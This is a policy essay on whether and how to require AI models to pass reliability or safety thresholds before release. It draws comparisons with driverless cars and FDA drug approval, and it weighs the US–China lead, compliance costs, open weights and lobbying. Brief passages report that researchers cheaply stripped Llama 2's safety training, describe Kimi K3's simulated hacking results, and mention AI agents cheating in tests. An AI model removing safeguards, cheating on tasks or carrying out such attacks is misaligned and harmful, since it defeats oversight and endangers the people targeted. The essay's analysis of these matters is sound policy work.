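It is very hard to prove statistically that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver before selling it. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, 12.5 years. Measuring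 the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Companies can learn more quickly from common accidents than from rare ones. The insurer Swiss Re compared claims for 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with claims for human drivers, and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo. Using injury claims this way is similar to a drug regulator using tumour size in place of survival. The claims are good evidence about ordinary crashes, but the rare fatal ones could have different causes.

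In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran 500 scenarios that varied how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Over the long run, waiting saved no lives in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

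A simpler example shows why. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and cars that are 10 per cent safer could do a quarter of the driving. They would save 1,000 lives a year, so a ten-year delay would lead to 10,000 more deaths. If the cars end up equally safe with or without the delay, it saves no lives later to offset those deaths.

Waiting could still be right if an early release made later cars worse. For example, if an early accident caused a backlash that left self-driving cars only 50 per cent safer than people, while waiting would have made them 90 per cent safer, then waiting would save 4,000 more lives a year and make up the 10,000 in two and a half years. A backlash did follow an accident in San Francisco in 2023, when a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding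 the service in 2024.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than requiring them to match the average driver, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. About 30 per cent of American road deaths involve a drunk driver, so a car only 10 per cent safer than the American average might be more dangerous than a sober person. As well as requiring approval, the Act makes a company responsible for how the car drives itself after it is sold.

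A threshold for everyday AI work could use the same "careful and competent" standard, but officials would still have to devise tests for it.

### When waiting is worth it

The strongest examples of harm from delay come from medicine. In 1978, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug, could save 10,000 American lives a year if the FDA approved it. But practolol also shows why regulators hesitate, because British doctors had by then discovered that it could damage patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker had withdrawn it from general use. Other drugs of the same type turned out to be safer, so the best policy would have been to approve those sooner.

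Officials have a personal reason to wait too long. If they approve a harmful product, its victims can appear on television and at congressional hearings. Patients who die because a good product is late usually don't learn that it could have saved them. Nor would most people harmed by the delay of an AI model know that it might have found a disease in their scan or a flaw in their hospital's software.

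*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm than delaying a medicine, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. The harm depends on what the new model adds, since people can usually keep using the old one while they wait for approval. Patients waiting for the first treatment for their disease have no older drug to use.

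A simple calculation shows when a delay is justified. If a new model would bring benefits of B a year beyond those of existing models, delaying it by t years costs B × t. If a catastrophe would do harm H, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the probability of a catastrophe by more than

B × t / H.

Suppose a new model adds $20 billion a year, a review delays it by three months, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The delay costs $5 billion, so the review has to reduce the probability of a catastrophe by at least half a percentage point to be worth it. If the model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the review would prevent half of such catastrophes, the review is worth its cost. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the review isn't worth its cost even if it would prevent every catastrophe. People who disagree about AI approval often disagree about that probability,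 and they can't resolve that disagreement by looking at the history of drug approval.

RAND's argument for early release works well for failures like wrong air fares, because a company can learn from them and improve the product. Kalra and Groves could also reasonably assume that no car crash would end driving. The argument works badly for a catastrophe that might prevent anyone from benefiting from later improvements.

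Delay can also push people towards something worse. Mulligan notes that while people waited for Covid-19 vaccines, many used potentially harmful remedies that didn't need the FDA's approval. If a rule blocked the most reliable new model because it still failed too often, customers might keep using an older one that failed more. A rule that compared new models with those already on sale would avoid this problem for everyday errors. For dangerous capabilities, though, the older model may be safer because it can do less.

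### Whether AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Ezell argue that drug approval is possible only if the regulator knows what the product is and who makes it, there are ways to measure its risks, and companies find it hard to test or sell it in secret. They conclude that frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

Drug approval relies on a fixed product. Every packet of a pill contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients. With an AI model, each update, new tool or round of further training by a customer can make the old evidence out of date. Approving a specific version with specific tools would partly solve this, but would require many more approvals. A rejected model could also still do harm, unlike a rejected drug left on a shelf, because someone could steal it or its developer could use it internally.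 Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should begin before a large training run.

The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and doctors and pharmacists control most patients' access to it. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and anyone with an account can ask it for almost anything. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, therefore recommends regulating specific applications. This is the better approach for medical advice or lending, where an existing regulator can recognize mistakes. But an attacker looking for help with a weapon won't use an approved medical application, so somebody has to examine the general model as well.

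Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, how to detect the damage, and roughly how often to expect it. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and there may be dangers that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They regard the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the most important obstacle to approval regulation for AI. The obstacle is much smaller for wrong answers, unauthorised purchases and deleted files, because evaluators can already count them.

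An approval system needs a capable regulator. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks give the Federal Reserve hundreds of figures every quarter. The $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would pay for perhaps 75 experts at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, patients and outside scientists, whereas a developer can test a model privately and keep no record. Large training runs are easier to detect than these tests because they need huge data centres, and the small number of leading developers makes supervision easier. These advantages will shrink if training becomes much cheaper or moves to countries with weaker rules.

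The FDA's power over companies' future products should also carry over well to AI. Drug companies make most of their money from new products, so they need the agency's trust for every future application, and a company that deceives it risks years of slower approvals. AI developers depend on new products even more. AI Now argues that large technology firms can treat fines as a cost of business, but a developer would find it harder to budget for losing its next launch.

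Carpenter and Ezell think the missing conditions could develop over time. America's first federal drug law, in 1906, only let the government act against products already on sale. The government began requiring approval for safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as scientists developed better trials and statistics. Europe moved towards the stricter American system, so countries did not simply compete to have the weakest rules. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration, testing and incident reports, and require approval once they know what to measure.

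That would be a good plan for everyday reliability, because regulators could learn what to test from early mistakes that did no irreparable harm. It is riskier for catastrophes, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, because regulators may learn what they should have measured from an event that is hard to recover from. Congress passed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 after disasters, and it had 56 years after the first drug law, in 1906, to make these changes.

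## Competitiveness, market concentration and open models

A country that delayed an unsafe drug did not have to worry that a rival power would gain an advantage by selling it. Many AI developers and their allies argue that AI is different because strict release rules would let China overtake the United States. They also warn that compliance would cost too much, that the largest firms would gain from the rules, and that models anyone can download could never qualify.

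### America's lead over China

Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. In May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to *The Washington Post*. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that this lead has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI, the US government's testing body, reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, putting it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI rates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model, and calculates the chance of success from the difference between them. A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed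 about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about as good as American models that were two months old. Much of the disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of tests. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private set of programming tasks, which developers could not have trained their models on, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had also committed to its tests before seeing any results.

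Some other measures show almost no gap between US and Chinese models. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" and put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. But a percentage gap between two scores, unlike a lag in months, depends on where the scale starts. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, its predictions would not change, yet the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model would shrink from 37 per cent to 20.

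New tests can also change the rankings suddenly. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) describes a widely read index by the company Artificial Analysis, which added harder and less public tasks in late October. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth with 47. A Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models' lag could reach nine months. Seven to nine months is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026.

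### How much of the lead a rule could cost

Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese developers, a review holds back each new American model for three months, and the Chinese developers keep to their usual pace. If an American company works on its next model during the review, the lead of its newest product falls to five months and stays there. If the company had to stop work during every review, it would lose another three months each time, and its third model would come out a month after the Chinese equivalent. Altman's warning therefore applies much more strongly to a rule that interrupts training than to one that delays sales, although a delay in sales would still leave the company with less money for its next model.

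Chinese developers might not keep up their usual pace, however. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important figure is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, for instance through chip smuggling or distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that people linked to three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. 祁 cautions that the developers have not confirmed all the details, and that nobody can yet tell how much distillation helped them. To the extent that it did help, delaying an American release would also delay Chinese developers who copy from it.

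Computer chips probably affect the lead more than a review would. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, normally releases a major model every six months, but it expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is at least twice the delay in the example above. Distillation could weaken chip controls, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). A government worried about the lead therefore has reason to deal with both before it gives up on testing.

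The lead may also be starting to reinforce itself, because developers use their best models to build the next ones. 祁 cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably in large part because the company uses AI in its research. The estimate is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a rule on sales would barely slow this process, since a company can do research with a model it isn't allowed to sell. Limits on internal use, such as the computing caps in California's SB 27, could slow it much more.

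### Foreign sellers, foreign customers and armies

A condition on sale would apply to Chinese companies too. If Moonshot wanted to charge American customers for Kimi, it would have to pass the same test and wait the same three months, so American models would keep their eight-month lead in the American market. Chinese companies are used to pre-release tests, since they must pass the Chinese government's tests before they can serve the public at home.

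An American rule would not cover Chinese models sold in other countries, so a Brazilian hospital could buy one that no American regulator had examined. Price is one attraction of these models. In CAISI's 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models around the world. The rule would put American companies at a disadvantage abroad only if it also covered their exports. Congress could exempt exports, but that would let companies sell foreigners a model that had failed the American test. An agreement between countries to recognise one another's tests would be better, if enough of them wanted one.

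A rule on sales would not affect China's armed forces, which can use models that are not sold. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. If the rule put American forces at a disadvantage, that would be an argument for exempting them rather than for rejecting the whole rule. Commanders would still need to know how often their models fail, perhaps more than an airline does.

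Chan also testified that Chinese policymakers are less interested in building human-level AI than in spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. If he is right, the competition is partly over whose models people trust with real work, and a credible reliability test could help American companies win it.

### What compliance would cost

When Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Several companies have in fact kept products from Europeans or delivered them late:

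- Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns.
- Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones in 2024, blaming a competition law. They arrived in spring 2025, about five months after Americans got them.
- Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text from the EU in 2024, complaining of unpredictable regulation. Its licence for Llama 4 in 2025 did not let companies based in the EU use that model's image abilities directly.

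These cases show that European rules can delay a product by months or longer. They are weak evidence about reliability thresholds, because the companies objected mainly to privacy and competition rules. Meta's complaint about unpredictability resembles Stern's finding that unclear procedures caused much of the delay for medical devices.

Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern other kinds of rules. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company selling high-risk AI systems would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the required quality controls, and about €71,000 a year to maintain them. In November 2025, the Commission said that simplifying its digital laws could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers all European businesses and includes savings from simplifying data and cybersecurity rules.

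The cost of a reliability threshold would depend mostly on how strict it was. At $10 a job, testing an agent against a failure rate limit of 1 per cent costs about $40,000. Testing against a limit of one in a million takes three million jobs and costs $30 million.

Frontier developers could afford to spend even $30 million testing each model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. If it released four models a year, spent $30 million testing each, and paid 100 compliance staff $300,000 each, the total would be $150 million, or 4.5 per cent of that minimum. A company that spent $100 million a year, enough to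 bring it under the strictest parts of AB 1, could not afford the same programme.

### Whether rules would protect the largest firms

A rule with a high fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear. Testing that costs $30 million would take 0.15 per cent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 6 per cent at one with $500 million. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

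Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a deeper argument in reply to the 2023 licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, reasons as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm.
2. Regulators who insist on such a guarantee will therefore allow the public only a restricted service, while people inside the company keep the full model.
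3. The full model is far more useful, including for building better models, so insiders pull further ahead.
4. Newcomers who want to build a rival need permission from a licensing board, which the established companies will try to influence.

Howard concludes that licensing is a "potent centralization force", and that a law meant to make AI safe could give a few companies more power than any state. He would regulate risky uses of AI, such as those in medicine, and make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

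The second and third steps have held up well. Developers use stronger models internally than they sell, and those models seem to speed up their research. A slow approval process would widen the gap between the models they use and the ones they sell. The first step is weaker, because a threshold requires a low enough failure rate, not a guarantee. The fourth applies to rules that require a licence to train a model. If the rules restricted only sales, a newcomer could build any model, but investors might not finance it without knowing whether the product would pass.

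Data protection law offers the best evidence about small firms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, applies to companies of nearly every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites. A week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. People may have been better off without some of those apps, as with the ineffective drugs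 that disappeared after 1962.

The main AI proposals avoid much of this by exempting small developers. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours regulation, has argued for exempting companies that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare notes. An app maker with ten employees would fall far outside the FRONTIER Act's scope. The company most at risk is the challenger that has just grown large enough to be covered, because it must pay the whole fixed cost from a much smaller income than its rivals'.

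Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller companies by funding testing with a fee proportional to revenue, so that a challenger with a fortieth of the market leader's sales would pay a fortieth of its fee. Or they could rely more on a levy for each failure, which grows with use and gives large companies no automatic advantage. Minimum insurance and fixed bonds would increase that burden.

### When training gets cheaper

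Exemptions based on computing power will be harder to defend as training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and computing that costs $100 million today would cost about $550,000, even if chips became no cheaper.

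A fixed trigger of 10^26 FLOP would then exempt hundreds of companies and universities able to build a model as capable as today's best. If that model could help someone make a pathogen, the law would not cover the danger it was meant to prevent. But if a regulator lowered the trigger by a factor of 180 to keep up, organisations with a few dozen employees would have the same duties as a frontier company, and Howard's prediction would start to come true.

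Neither choice is good, but the problem is smaller for everyday mistakes. A law could ignore computing power and cover any product with, say, ten million users, since the company behind a product that popular can usually pay for a few thousand test jobs. For dangerous capabilities, the law would have to cover smaller models, and the government could keep the burden down by testing small developers' models itself for free. A short test could clear most of these models because they would clearly lack the capability in question.

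### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Howard argues that "we cannot ensure safety of the model itself", only of its use, and an open-weight developer has no control over use. It can't suspend a user, add a filter later or switch the model off the way Anthropic switched off Fable in June 2026.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that they undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with a single graphics processor and less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. Testing how often an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests is therefore nearly pointless. Evaluators have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, and assess what the model could do without them.

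An open-weight model could pass that kind of test if it weren't capable of the harm. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, is a close case. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared its hacking ability with that of the leading American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
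| Took full control of the target program, out of 41 tasks on browser flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole network attack, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best |

Kimi K3 would have passed a rule against models that can take over a browser, but might have failed one against models that can attack a small company's network unaided. It succeeded in one of ten attempts on a simulated network, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the result would probably have depended on who had the burden of proof. The simulated network also had no defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and Moonshot went on to release the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed reported.

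Open models also limit how long any threshold could hold back a dangerous ability. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If a regulator kept a closed model off the market because of what it could do, an open one might offer much the same ability a few months later. Kimi K3's results suggest that the delay is longer for advanced hacking, which gives defenders more time to repair their software. An American rule could forbid American companies to publish an open model with dangerous abilities, but it could not remove copies of a Chinese one that people around the world had already downloaded.

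There are good reasons not to ban open models altogether. Howard compares them to the open-source software that runs most websites, and argues that many independent experts will find and counter more threats than a few employees of one company. Reliability research supports his argument, since several methods for estimating rare failures need access to a model's internals, which open models such as Llama and Qwen gave researchers. An open model also stays the same until its user changes it. A hospital that tested one in January could run the identical model in December, whereas a company that hosts a model may update it several times a year and make the hospital's test results obsolete.

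For everyday mistakes, a threshold could apply to whoever charges for the finished product. An American cloud company that sold access to Kimi K3 would have to meet it, and could test the version it offered. The rule wouldn't cover a person running the model at home, but the model's mistakes would then mostly affect only that person. For dangerous capabilities, the model has to be tested before its weights are published, with a wider safety margin than a closed model would need, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards.

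### A race in which caution loses customers

Some people in the industry want a common rule for competitive reasons. A developer that spends three months on extra testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A common rule would remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer to do the tests.

Suppose two developers share a $10 billion market equally. Three months of testing costs a developer $100 million, and if only one developer tests, it loses $2 billion of sales to the other. Each developer that skips the tests causes $500 million of expected losses for both companies, because an accident would turn customers against the whole industry. The table shows what the first developer would earn.

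| | The second developer tests | The second developer skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer tests | $4.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| The first developer skips the tests | $6.5 billion | $4.0 billion |

Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn $4 billion each. A law requiring both to do the tests would raise each developer's earnings to $4.9 billion, before counting any benefit to the public.

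The companies gain from the law only if it covers enough of their competitors. If a foreign developer were not covered and took more than $900 million of sales from each of them, they would be better off without the law. The race argument and the China argument therefore both depend on how many customers would switch to a model that had not passed the test. The race argument looks stronger in the American market, where foreign sellers would face the same test, and the China argument looks stronger in markets without one.

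Some caution seems to put developers at little disadvantage. In Gray Swan's December tests, the agents that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are also among the most capable on sale. Competition is more likely to make developers drop precautions that customers don't notice, such as protecting weights from theft or checking whether a model can help with a biological weapon. The clause in OpenAI's framework about adjusting to less careful rivals suggests that the company expects this pressure.

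### Which companies support binding rules

Anthropic has been the most prominent corporate supporter. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. He called for mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Axios article correctly predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

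OpenAI and Google have published blueprints that back federal legislation in principle, but they have disagreed with Anthropic about how demanding the rules should be. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with both companies over the proposal.

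OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

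Earle reported that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI transparency law, in a congressional primary. He lost to Micah Lasher after Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, campaigned against him. The lobbying totals don't include what the companies asked for, and Nvidia has an interest in chip exports as well as model safety.

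Checking whether a rule would burden competitors more than its sponsor is more useful than examining the sponsor's motives, which don't settle whether the rule is good. Anthropic's leaked draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government, which would spare small rivals as much as Anthropic, so the bill is weak evidence of a plan to shut them out. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that safety advocates attacked the bill as too weak and that Anthropic, which had a reputation for promoting safety, found itself on the defensive.

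Some AI company employees have been more critical than their employers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Such warnings have added to the demand for regulation, though they don't amount to support for any particular reliability threshold.

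### Whether Congress should override state laws

The most bitter dispute of 2026 has been over whether a federal law should replace state ones. In June, seven weeks before Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he and Rep. Trahan published a 269-page draft bill. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). Labour unions and consumer groups opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Some industry groups also disliked it (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

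Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung were among the companies lobbying Congress to override state rules. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that about a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at the industry's expense to meet executives and lobbyists from these and other companies. Anthropic told Congress that month to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*), but Anthropic's own draft in October would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that, after the backlash, the company said the wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

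The companies have a fair point about reliability thresholds in particular. If ten states each set a different threshold and required a separate test of three million jobs, a developer would pay $300 million to test one model, and the ten tests would mostly give the same information. States could avoid this by accepting one another's test results while keeping their own thresholds. A developer would then pay for one test, and the strictest large state would in effect set the national standard, as California has often done for car emissions.

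A federal law could do this more simply than state laws, but only if it included a reliability threshold. The June draft would have suspended state laws without setting a maximum failure rate, so for three years no American legislature could have tested one. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators were still arguing in September about how far their own bill should go. Until Congress agrees on a standard, the first American trial of a reliability threshold is most likely to happen in a state.
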